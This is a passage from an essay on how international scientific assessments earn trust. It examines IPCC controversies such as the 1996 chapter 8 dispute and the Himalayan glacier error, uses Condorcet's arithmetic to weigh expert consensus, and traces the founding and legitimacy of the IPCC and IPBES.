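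Authors don't always use the scales consistently either. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that critics found the scales were used unevenly in the fifth assessment and the distinctions between them were unclear. It also notes that the IPCC had not updated the system since 2010.

### The 1996 dispute over chapter 8

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid, where they approved the summary of the second assessment's physical-science volume line by line and accepted its chapters. After several lines of caveats, the summary reached a new conclusion, that "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

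The finding rested on chapter 8, on whether the climate was changing more than natural variation would explain, and whether people were the cause. Its convening lead author, a young climate scientist named Ben Santer, revised the chapter in early December, after the delegates had gone home. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, write that he clarified some passages at the request of reviewers and delegates, and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one and his already had an executive summary at the front. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, authorised the changes. Nobody reviewed the chapter again before the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome later that month.

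The Global Climate Coalition (1996), an industry lobby group, accused the IPCC of altering the chapter improperly, and a trade paper, *Energy Daily*, reported the accusation on 22 May 1996. Three weeks later the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated it in the *Wall Street Journal*. He quoted sentences expressing doubt that were in the Madrid draft but not in the published chapter, and called the affair a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not attended the meetings or asked Santer or the IPCC for an explanation. Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the rules had required him to respond to comments. In an email that June, Santer (1996) wrote that he had hoped any controversy would be about the science and not the scientists. He spent most of the summer defending himself.

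Edwards and Schneider reject the charge of fraud. Before Madrid, Santer had presented the evidence for hours to about six dozen scientists in Asheville, North Carolina, who changed some of the wording but left the basic conclusions largely intact. No member government ever supported the accusation. One of their concessions is that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance, and nobody had defined when a chapter became final. This concession is more believable because Schneider, who had signed Santer's reply, was hardly neutral.

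The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, complained more broadly that the revisions looked political. Its *Hot Politics* points out that the US State Department had advised authors to modify the text, and that IPCC officials spoke of making the chapter conform to a summary that government delegates had voted on. The journal *Nature* called the lobby group's analysis generally false, but allowed that the changes might have produced a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions. Adjusting a chapter to fit its own summary is a reasonable cause for concern, even if nobody has committed fraud. The IPCC still permits such changes, though authors now have to list them.

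The dispute led the IPCC to rewrite its procedures in 1999 and create the post of review editor. Evidence that the IPCC lost authority among governments is harder to find. On 17 July 1996, during the dispute, the US official Tim Wirth quoted the report at length when he announced that the United States would support binding emission targets. But his administration already leaned towards action, so this is only weak evidence that the attack failed.

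### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In the second crisis, the IPCC really had made a mistake. The chapter on Asia in its 2007 volume on impacts gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Glaciers that size can't melt that quickly. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine's interview with an Indian glaciologist.

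Several safeguards should have caught this. The rules required authors to check the quality of any source that had not been peer reviewed. The Japanese government asked during the review how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. The chapter also had review editors, a post created after the last crisis. The date did not appear in the summary for policymakers, which may be one reason it went unnoticed for more than two years.

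When an Indian government paper questioned how fast the glaciers were retreating, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence in assessing the glaciers. The admission came two months after someone published more than a thousand emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, in what became known as "Climategate". Critics said the emails showed researchers hiding data and keeping rival papers out of IPCC reports. British inquiries found no dishonesty but criticised the scientists' lack of openness.

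The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010. According to *Peer Review*, the committee found the review process essentially sound but feared that authors short of time might overlook important comments. It also criticised the impacts volume for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence.

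The IPCC responded with new guidance on the use of literature and the role of review editors, the guidance on uncertainty by Mastrandrea and colleagues, and a draft procedure for correcting errors, which it formally adopted in May 2011. It also set up groups to work on governance, conflicts of interest and communications. The council had also asked for clear labels on sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the current rules put those sources in the same reference list as everything else.

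Asayama, De Pryck and Hulme argue in *Controversies* that disputes like these help the IPCC learn, and they credit the reforms with defusing this one. The fifth and sixth assessments brought no error scandal on the same scale, which fits their view, but IPCC authors who remembered 2010 would probably have taken more care whatever the rules.

### What the scandals did to trust

US surveys differ on whether Climategate damaged trust in scientists. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) reports that in national polls, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010. Trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming also fell, mostly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the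 subject. The psychologist Jon Krosnick asked different questions and found no decline. About 70% of his respondents trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2008, 2009 and 2010.

Neither set of polls isolates the IPCC's effect on public opinion. The emails were unrelated to the glacier date, most people had heard little about either, and unemployment had risen steeply in the meantime.

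Governments' actions are more informative. In December 2010, countries meeting in Cancún cited the fourth IPCC assessment when they agreed to try to hold warming below 2 °C. The Dutch parliament, however, asked for a check of the regional chapters after the assessment's volume on impacts stated that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the true figure is 26%. The government's environmental assessment agency, which had itself supplied the wrong figure, carried out the check and found nothing that undermined the main conclusions. If authority means that others accept findings without checking them, the IPCC lost some with the Dutch parliament, at least for a few months, but kept enough elsewhere for its report to support a global target.

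### When agreement is evidence

Most people who accept that humans are warming the planet have never looked at the evidence. They accept it because they have heard that nearly all climate scientists do. This can be a perfectly good reason, but it depends on three premises:

1. The experts are competent, so that each is more likely than not to be right about the question.
2. Their judgements are at least partly independent, so that one expert's mistake does not carry over to all the others.
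3. Nothing apart from the evidence pushes them towards the same answer.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic of majority judgment in 1785. If 11 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22%, where 462 is the number of ways to pick six judges from 11. Adding the chances for seven through 11 gives about a 75% chance that the majority is right. The majority is therefore right considerably more often than any single judge, and with more judges it would be right more often still.

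If ten of them instead copy the eleventh, the vote is always 11 to 0. That looks far more impressive, but the vote is right only 60% of the time.

Even partial copying makes a majority less reliable. Suppose eleven judges are each right 60% of the time. If three of them always vote together and the other eight are independent, the majority is right about 70% of the time. If six vote together, they are a majority by themselves, and the figure falls to 60%, the same as for a single judge, however carefully the other five think. Competence matters just as much. If eleven independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and consulting more such judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

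An outsider usually sees only the vote. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be unanimous less than once in 250 cases. If she repeatedly finds them unanimous, either they are right much more often than that or they are not independent. She can't tell which from the vote alone, so she has to look at how they reached their opinions.

IPCC authors do not reach their conclusions independently. They meet until they find wording they can all sign, so 198 authors cannot be counted as 198 separate votes. They also read the same literature. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* estimates that only 11 of the works cited in the 2021 volume were not in English, although authors may have read others that they didn't cite. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident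 in it, and suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

This also affects the confidence grid, where agreement is one of the two axes. If experts agree because they have copied each other, the copying raises the confidence rating.

Discussion makes experts less independent, but it can also make them more competent, because an author with a bad argument may hear why it is bad. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and discussion raises that to 80%, they do better than a majority vote of the original independent judges, even if they all end up with the same opinion. Scientists also have a strong incentive to dissent, since overturning an accepted result is a quick way to become famous. Independence between lines of evidence matters more than independence between people. Thermometers on land, measurements of ocean heat and satellite records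 of ice all indicate warming, and an error in one would not produce the same error in the others. The three premises therefore hold up well for the basic finding that the planet is warming, but they do much worse on a narrower question.

### The ice that the fourth assessment left out

In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. A casual reader would have thought the worst case had become milder.

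Ice sheets lose mass by sliding into the sea as well as by melting, and researchers had recently watched glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speed up in ways that no model reproduced. The 2007 range excluded any further acceleration of this kind. The summary stated this and added that if ice flow increased in line with temperature, the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres. It also warned that even larger rises were possible and gave no upper bound. Many people still took the 59 centimetres in the table for a ceiling.

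The case casts doubt on all three premises. Experts were competent on how seawater expands as it warms, but nobody had a tested model of fast-flowing ice, and adding more experts who didn't know the answer would not have helped. The models were not independent in the way that mattered, because they all had this same gap. Their agreement on a range was therefore no evidence of how much fast-flowing ice would add.

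*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which draws on interviews with participants, gives the best account of pressure to converge. It found that new observations had made IPCC authors less certain about West Antarctica, but that how the IPCC had chosen them and how the writing groups worked together also mattered. Projecting the range of possible futures became too difficult, so the IPCC authors gave no projection. A group that needs everyone's agreement can always get it by dropping the part on which people disagree, which in this case was the most dangerous part.

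Later assessments restored the contribution from ice to their sea-level projections. In 2021, the IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions reached about one metre. The IPCC added in its summary that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), including the same three researchers, proposed a general explanation in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and the paper argues that this leads them to favour the less alarming of the estimates their evidence allows. It cites several effects of warming that IPCC assessments of physical science had underestimated, and examines West Antarctica and Arctic ozone loss in detail. If this is right, the third premise fails in the direction of understatement, the opposite of the bias alleged by critics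 who call climate scientists alarmist.

The thesis is plausible, but its proponents selected the cases that support it. They acknowledge some overestimates, but nobody has scored a random sample of old predictions. The Himalayan date was a large error toward more drama, although it came from the impacts volume, which relied more on reports from outside the journals. It's also debatable whether the 2007 sea-level range belongs among these cases, since the IPCC could say that it refused to guess and told readers so, as honest experts should when they don't know.

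Even if Brysse and colleagues are right, expert agreement keeps much of its value. Suppose an official knows that a panel is cautious about making alarming claims. She has more reason to believe its members when they agree on something alarming, because doing so goes against their inclination, and less reason when they agree that a danger has an upper limit. She can treat the panel's estimate as a minimum and plan for something worse.

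### Letting the disagreement show

Soon after the 2007 report, Oppenheimer and three co-authors drew a lesson from the ice sheets. According to Budescu and colleagues, they proposed that the IPCC, which had emphasised consensus, should concentrate more in future assessments on what the models might be getting wrong.

The simplest option is to publish wider ranges that include unlikely extremes. An engineer building a harbour wall may care more about the 5% chance of a very large rise in sea level than about the middle estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe such outcomes. However, a lobbyist can quote whichever end of a wide range suits him.

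Assessment bodies can also print minority views. Under the IPCC's rules, reports must already include scientifically valid minority opinions, and review editors should make sure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. But the majority will usually decide which opinions are valid. Too strict a test makes the provision useless, while too loose a test gives two people with a weak argument the same space as two hundred with a strong one, and readers conclude that the experts are split.

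Structured expert elicitation goes further and addresses the three premises directly. An organiser asks each expert separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate, so nobody can copy. In one common version, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. The organiser then combines the estimates using a formula that gives more weight to experts who do well on the test and whose ranges are neither too narrow nor too wide. The published results don't link answers to names, so no one has to fear looking alarmist.

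Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) used this method with 22 ice-sheet specialists in *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*. Under high emissions, the 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 extended beyond two metres, far above the figures in the IPCC assessments of the time. The 2021 IPCC report drew on the study for its low-confidence projections.

Elicitation can't create knowledge, and if all 22 specialists share a blind spot, the weighted average will reflect it. Skill on test questions may not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century. Getting governments to endorse the result may also be harder, because delegates can hardly negotiate a weighted average the way they can argue over a sentence.

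A last possibility is to have more than one team. By Condorcet's arithmetic, two groups that reach the same finding without conferring provide better evidence than one group twice the size. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, warns that parallel efforts could fragment the consensus, which is a real risk if the aim is to give governments one clear message. He thinks that AI research has ways to produce and collect evidence but none to form a consensus, and wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to fill that gap. With the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, governments now have two reports on AI to compare. The more authors, sources and drafts the two share, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides.

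## Legitimacy, or who takes part and who owns the process

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that greenhouse gases would probably warm the planet substantially within decades. The US Department of Energy thought the science was too uncertain, and it also called the scientists' report inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. More evidence could not have answered the second objection, which was about legitimacy, meaning an audience's belief that the process was fair and took account of the people concerned.

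A government can base that belief on participation, ownership or both. It participates when its scientists write or review the report, or when its officials attend the meetings. It shares ownership of the process when it commissions the work with others, helps choose the questions and has to approve the result. A Kenyan hydrologist can write a chapter of a report that Kenya's government didn't ask for, and the government can vote to approve a report that no Kenyan worked on. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* similarly distinguishes international assessments, which have scientists from many countries, from intergovernmental ones, whose members are states.

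Most large bodies now offer governments both participation in the process and ownership of it, so it is hard to tell which one wins them over. The histories of the climate and biodiversity panels help, because in both fields governments took over a task that scientists had started without them.

### What was new at Villach

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored the 1985 Villach conference. The same three had held a conference there in 1980, which concluded that a plan to manage carbon dioxide would be premature. In 1985 the scientists told governments that their policies on energy and emissions could greatly affect future warming, and asked the sponsors to consider a treaty if necessary.

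The science had hardly changed between the 1980 meeting and the 1985 conference. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) compares the 1985 findings with earlier ones. The conference estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range as in a 1979 US report. The conference's background study gave a wider range than that, and it projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than the 1980 meeting had expected.

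Franz explains this by who attended and when they met. Methane, nitrous oxide and other gases together seemed to matter almost as much as carbon dioxide, which meant that the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide could arrive by 2030, within the lifetime of many participants or their children. Researchers had reported this before, but Villach also brought in engineers and biologists who had not heard it and whose work depended on a stable climate. An official from Alberta had asked the conference chairman, James Bruce, whether the province was wasting money rescuing farms in an area that might stay dry. The participants came in a personal capacity, so none had to defend a national position. In March 1985 governments had adopted a convention on the ozone layer, which made a second treaty about the atmosphere look possible. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had urged caution before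 Congress a year earlier, told the meeting that he had changed his mind and now wanted work on a climate treaty to begin.

Clark and colleagues report that Wendy Torrance (apparently the same researcher under a later name) also gave political context most of the credit in her chapter for their 2006 volume. If she is right, Villach fits poorly with the view that better assessments cause better policy. It also fits poorly with the view that governments ignore work they do not own, because governments noticed Villach.

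The organisers made little effort to distribute the Villach report. Its conclusions spread mainly through *Our Common Future*, the widely read 1987 report of a UN commission led by Norway's Gro Harlem Brundtland. *Our Common Future* took its passages on climate almost entirely from Villach. According to Franz, the US Energy Department wanted people to disregard the Villach report, but its loud complaints drew attention to it.

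### The advisory group

In July 1986, on the conference's recommendation, the sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists six members, though other accounts add a seventh. The members were eminent and included a Soviet physicist and an Egyptian botanist. Another member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled his doubts about a group that "had no money and no muscle".

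Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in late 1987. The participants proposed holding warming to 0.1 °C per decade, a limit they based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate. Agrawala objects that nobody could justify a single threshold for every ecosystem and economy, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists are not specially qualified to make. The proposal also didn't really come from the group, because many of its members were too busy to have much say in the workshops.

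The group's worst defect was that it served the wrong audience. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three sponsoring organisations. The members did not have to report to those organisations' governing bodies or to national governments. The International Science Council, the successor to one of the sponsors, also says the group was aimed more at the sponsors' leaders than at policymakers. The officials who would have to design any climate policy knew little about the group's work and had no say in its priorities.

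### Who wanted governments in charge

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just steered governments to the ozone convention and wanted to do the same for climate. After Villach he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action. A board of US agencies discussed his letter during 1986. The agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was and whether to act, but they could all accept an assessment run by governments. Agrawala reconstructs their reasons from documents and interviews.

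| Who | What they wanted | What an intergovernmental panel gave them |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Official experts in any international assessment | Governments would help to choose the experts |
| White House | No expensive action on uncertain evidence | Time, while the panel studied the problem |
| US Environmental Protection Agency and State Department | A climate treaty, once governments had examined the science | Other countries' involvement, which made a treaty more likely |
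| WMO | To stop Tolba from dominating climate as he had ozone | Joint control with UNEP |

The WMO's Executive Council called for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988. The Council's call came a year before a conference in Toronto, held during a heat wave in June 1988, that called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Agrawala uses these dates to correct a popular story, told later by some participants, that the conference helped to bring about the IPCC. The hot summer may have increased interest in the panel, but it can't have prompted the Council's request.

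Pearce and Mahony (2023) also describe competing parts of the US government as keen to have governments oversee such consequential research. Allan, in notes on the literature, writes more bluntly that the IPCC's purpose was to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. Skodvin thinks control was a likely motive for the United States in particular. The United States chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses, and reportedly used the position to argue that its existing measures worked and that further ones weren't urgent. So its officials were promoting government ownership partly to slow climate policy, and ownership did give governments power over the text, which has taken away some of the IPCC's independence.

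### Filling the seats

Not all the governments that owned the IPCC took part in it at first. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended the first plenary. The head of the WMO had asked for a panel that was geographically fair but small enough to work. These aims conflicted, and the IPCC soon gave up on staying small.

Bolin, who became its first chair, had anticipated the problem. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked him why the world needed yet another assessment, he answered that many developing countries did not trust reports if their own scientists and policymakers had played no part in them. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he added.

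Brazil and Mexico soon proved him right. Both distrusted the IPCC, whose first assessment had involved few people from developing countries. A small task force with members from the IPCC, UNEP and the WMO was preparing elements of a climate treaty, and the two governments pressed for the UN General Assembly to take over, which it did in December 1990. Distrust of the panel was only part of their case, since they also argued that climate was a development issue and not just a technical one. Still, they had the same formal rights in the IPCC as Britain or Sweden, and those rights did not reassure them, because equal rights are of little use to a government that cannot send anyone to the meetings.

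The IPCC then spent heavily on participation. In 1989 it paid about $254,000 for 85 trips by experts from developing countries, and by the mid-1990s such travel made up almost half of its annual trust fund spending. Rules adopted in 1993 required every chapter to have a lead author from a developing country and every working group to have one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The number of non-OECD countries attending the plenary rose to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

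Authorship has changed more slowly. By the IPCC's count, 44% of the experts it chose in 2018 for the sixth assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition. In August 2025 it chose 664 experts from 111 countries for the seventh assessment, and that share rose to 51%. The share of women rose from 33% to 46%. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), however, grouped authors by region and found that 42% in several recent reports came from Europe and 19% from North America and the Caribbean. Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, although they have more than three-quarters of the world's people. The two counts differ partly because the IPCC's figure includes economies in transition such as Russia, which Carnegie probably counted as part of Europe.

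It isn't obvious what share of authors from developing countries would be fair. If authors should mirror the world's population, the IPCC is still far off. If they should mirror the world's climate researchers, it may already favour developing countries, because rich countries train and employ most of them. Observer organisations and the working groups' support staff fill gaps in the author teams, according to *Participant Diversity*, a chapter on who takes part in the IPCC.

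IPBES builds regional balance into its structure. A panel of 25 experts, five from each of the five UN regions, oversees its scientific work. The 145 main authors of its 2019 global assessment came from 50 countries.

Even a perfectly balanced team can assess only the research that exists. Agrawala found that the IPCC's first two assessments had very little information on how climate change would affect developing countries, so their authors often generalised from data on a few rich ones. An author from Benin who can find no studies of Benin's rivers will end up summarising studies of rivers elsewhere, such as the Rhine. The IPCC could not easily pay for new research either. Bolin deliberately kept it away from setting research priorities, because he expected a political fight if its experts could direct the money. Taking part did train some people. A Cuban lead author told Agrawala that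 more than 50 Cuban scientists had learned from working on IPCC chapters and workshops, but he thought Cuba had benefited because it already had educated specialists, which many poor countries lacked.

### When the authors' method is the problem

An assessment can disadvantage a country even if all its measurements are correct. Its authors may leave out evidence, or choose a framing or method that favors other countries.

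The chapter on the social costs of climate change in the IPCC's 1995 volume on economics and policy valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Economists usually derive such values from what people will pay to reduce a risk, and richer people can pay more. Delegates from poorer countries could reasonably object that this method counted ten deaths in their countries as no more than one in Europe. In July 1995 the plenary failed to approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened in the IPCC.

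Agrawala suspects that the authors dismissed critical comments during the review, which the rules then allowed. If so, taking part did not help the critics. Governments could stop the report only because they owned the process.

### The Indian case

India is a demanding test because it had many scientists and officials who could read these reports. Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* finds that international bodies such as the IPCC had little influence on Indian policymaking. His chapter *Whose Experts?*, in the volume by Clark and colleagues, examines why, focusing on where the experts came from.

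A dispute from 1991 shows why that might matter. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, publishes a regular report that Clark and colleagues count among the global assessments. Its 1990 edition ranked India among the five largest emitters of greenhouse gases. Two Indian campaigners, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, responded with a pamphlet called *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They objected mainly to how the institute had accounted for the emissions that oceans and forests absorb. It had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the biggest allowances. If every person on Earth received an equal share instead, India would be well within its limit. Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from an American's car.

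The institute had to choose a rule for sharing out the ocean, because no measurement can settle that question, and Indians had no say in the choice. After an episode like this, an Indian official has good reason to ask who produced the next set of global figures.

Representation probably doesn't explain everything. In the early 1990s, hundreds of millions of Indians had no electricity and the government had no obligation to limit emissions, so even a flawless report with many Indian authors might have changed little. Having a prominent Indian in the process did not guarantee Indian agreement either. Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian who chaired the IPCC, clashed with the Indian government over the Himalayan glaciers.

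### An assessment that nobody had requested

Biodiversity also had an unowned assessment, far larger than the advisory group on greenhouse gases. About 1,500 scientists contributed to UNEP's Global Biodiversity Assessment, a book of more than 1,100 pages published in November 1995. This was broad participation by the standards of the time. But the assessment had little effect on the work of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who stood to use it most. They had not requested it and had no part in approving it.

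The lack of a request is the usual explanation, and it fits the facts. But the book may also have come too early. The treaty had been in force for less than two years, and its parties were still working out how to run it, so they had few decisions that required 1,100 pages of science. A single case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The organisers of the next attempt, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, took the first explanation seriously. The assessment ran from 2001 to 2005, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for it. Its organisers got several environmental treaty bodies to endorse it as a source of information for the treaties' parties, and gave those bodies seats on its board alongside UN agencies, companies, campaign groups and indigenous organisations. About 1,360 experts took part and concluded that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 benefits from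 nature they examined. Governments had some ownership of the process, but much less than in the IPCC, because they did not negotiate the text.

Robert Watson, who co-chaired this assessment, had also chaired the Global Biodiversity Assessment and then the IPCC. Watson and Gitay argue that scientists and decision-makers should work closely together throughout an assessment, and that decision-makers' needs should shape the research that comes before it. The agricultural assessment IAASTD, another of Watson's projects, went further in this direction. Scoones, in *Global Engagements with Global Assessments*, describes it as an attempt to answer complaints about top-down assessments dominated by rich countries.

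The Millennium Assessment was a one-time project, and deciding what should follow it took seven years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026) describes the steps. A January 2005 conference in Paris proposed talks on a permanent source of scientific expertise on biodiversity. France supported regional consultations, which ended in 2007 and then merged with UNEP's own follow-up. Governments and other interested groups met in Malaysia in 2008 and Kenya in 2009, and agreed in South Korea in June 2010 to recommend a new platform. That December, the UN General Assembly asked UNEP to set it up. After two more sessions on its functions and rules, governments founded IPBES in Panama City in April 2012.

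The IPCC took three years to get from the Villach conference to its first session, and a few officials in Washington and Geneva designed most of it in private. IPBES took more than twice as long because far more governments helped to design it. *Knowing like a global expert organization* calls the two foundings "constitutional moments" in how the world organizes scientific assessment and relates it to policy.

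### Whose knowledge counts

IPBES also took a broader view of who should take part. Indigenous peoples and rural communities manage much of the land that biologists study, and they know things about it that journals have not published, such as when a fish run used to start or which plants disappeared after a dam opened. IPCC assessments rely mainly on published literature, while IPBES assessments are also supposed to include knowledge gathered directly from these communities, for instance through workshops.

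The research institute IIED (2026) interviewed people about indigenous knowledge in IPBES and the IPCC. It reports that IPBES's founding framework and multi-evidence approach do the most to help include this knowledge in its work. IPBES authors treat indigenous, local and scientific knowledge as equally valid systems, whose evidence may agree, conflict or stand alone. IPBES's second global assessment, due in 2028, will have a chapter on these knowledge systems. IIED describes the IPCC's progress as incremental.

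There is a good scientific argument for this. A herder's memory of where the snow lay and a satellite's record of it share no instruments or assumptions, so their agreement is strong evidence. When they conflict, an author who regards both as equally valid has no obvious way to decide between them, and always siding with the satellite would mean not treating them as equal. Readers who trust an assessment because of peer review may also trust it less when some of its evidence has not been peer reviewed.

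Indigenous peoples take part in IPBES but do not own the process, because they are only observers in its plenary. At the plenary's February 2026 session, governments argued over whether the summary of a report on business should mention human rights and the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples. A forum of indigenous organisations welcomed the recognition of indigenous peoples' knowledge but protested that the recognition did not extend to their right to self-determination.

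The framework also caused a dispute about vocabulary. The Millennium Assessment had popularised the term "ecosystem services" for the benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water or pollinated crops. Some governments, including Bolivia, disliked language that made nature sound like a supplier. The framework that the plenary adopted in December 2013 therefore used terms from different worldviews side by side, with "nature's gifts" next to "ecosystem goods and services". IPBES later settled on "nature's contributions to people" to cover both.

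In 2018 the ecologist Sandra Díaz and 29 colleagues defended the new term in the journal *Science*. They argued that ecologists and economists had shaped research on ecosystem services, which had largely failed to engage other social scientists, the humanities and indigenous peoples. The new approach gave culture a central role. It used a general list of 18 categories for comparing places, but also let authors describe a place in its inhabitants' own terms, so they did not have to classify a sacred grove as "recreation". It also covered harmful contributions, such as disease.

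Researchers who had spent years on ecosystem services were annoyed. Leon Braat, who edited the journal Ecosystem Services, and others including the economist Robert Costanza replied that their field had long included cultural values and social scientists. They thought Díaz and her colleagues had attacked a caricature of the field and relabelled an existing idea. They also feared that a new term would confuse officials who had only just learned the old one.

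The critics have a strong case on content, because many of the 18 categories closely resemble the older ones. But legitimacy depends on what an audience believes. If a government or an indigenous organisation will work with one phrase but not the other, the choice matters even when the science is the same. Nobody seems to have shown that the new term changed how readily such audiences accept IPBES's findings. IPBES still uses both terms, with "ecosystem services" in its name and "nature's contributions to people" in the title of an assessment due in 2026.

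### Do governments accept only what they helped to make?

People who design assessment bodies often say that governments accept only what they helped to make. The argument behind this has four premises.

1. Governments can't check most findings for themselves, so they judge the people and the process.
2. When a finding could cost them a lot, they suspect that rivals or campaigners have shaped it.
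3. Helping to make the assessment removes this suspicion, because officials see how the authors reached their findings and can block unfair treatment.
4. Nothing else removes it.

The first premise is true of most countries on most subjects, though a government with many specialists of its own can check more. The US Department of Energy and Brazil illustrate the second premise in opposite ways.

The best witness for the third is Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the first two years of the climate treaty negotiations. He told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate, and that the 1992 climate convention would "definitely not" have happened without the panel. Agrawala considers him impartial because he was not a scientist with a stake in the IPCC, though Ripert had chaired its committee on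 developing countries and Agrawala had himself worked for the IPCC as an analyst. Helping to make a report doesn't always lead to acceptance, as the refusal to approve the 1995 economics volume showed.

The fourth premise is false. During the 1980s, scientists assessed the ozone layer with little government involvement and few formal rules, and governments still signed a treaty. Agrawala thinks climate was different because controlling it would affect whole economies, while the chemicals that destroy ozone came from a much smaller industry. He also points out that the United States and most other rich countries already favoured action on ozone. The word "only" therefore has to be removed from the premise, which leaves the weaker claim that governments are more likely to accept a costly finding if they helped to make the assessment.

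Even this claim is open to question, because governments may have become ready to listen for other reasons, and the new bodies may merely have arrived at the right time. In the case of climate, there were plenty of other reasons, including the discovery of the ozone hole, the success of the ozone treaty and the hot summer of 1988.

In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute published the results of the advisory group's workshops in four volumes, and the IPCC published its first assessment. The subject and the governments were the same, and so was some of the expertise, since Bolin was involved in both. The IPCC's report had far more influence, which is hard to explain by political change alone because the politics were roughly the same for both. But the IPCC also had hundreds of authors, more money and more cautious conclusions, any of which could have helped, so the comparison can't show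 that government ownership made the difference. The Toronto conference's 20% target also had influence, although it came from no intergovernmental body. Campaigners and some governments were still using it as a benchmark in 1997.

Agrawala also compares climate with biodiversity and desertification. The 1992 Earth Summit launched treaties on climate and biodiversity, and talks on a third treaty, on desertification. By 1997 attention to biodiversity and desertification had faded, but governments were still negotiating seriously on climate, even though there had been no more dramatic summers to keep it in the news. He gives the IPCC part of the credit. His argument fits the poor reception of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, but the climate talks also mattered to oil companies and island states and involved large amounts of money, which might have kept climate on the agenda without any panel.

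Ownership may also be a result of political interest, since governments are most likely to found a body when they already want to hear from it. This explanation fits the IPCC less well, because its most powerful backer was partly hoping to delay action, yet signed a treaty four years later. It fits IPBES better, because governments spent seven years designing it. Hrabanski and Pesche (2015) compared successive biodiversity bodies and found that they opened up to non-scientists as indigenous peoples and developing countries gained weight in global negotiations. Governments cited the 2019 IPBES assessment in their 2022 plan to halt biodiversity loss. They may have done so because they owned the process, or because the countries and movements that had shaped IPBES were by then also shaping the negotiations.

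Governments' ownership of the process probably made a real difference in climate, where unwilling governments had the most to lose and a rival body they did not own was available at the same time. In biodiversity, the evidence is too thin to tell. Ownership also does not commit a government permanently. At the February 2026 session of IPBES, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the body welcomed five new members, a sixth joined before the session ended, and the chair reported that the United States intended to leave.

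## Relevance, or being tied to a decision and arriving in time

A finding can be important without being relevant, because relevance depends on whether the audience thinks the finding bears on a decision they face. How fast ice slides off West Antarctica matters to hundreds of millions of people, but a mayor who isn't planning to build anything this decade has no use for that information yet.

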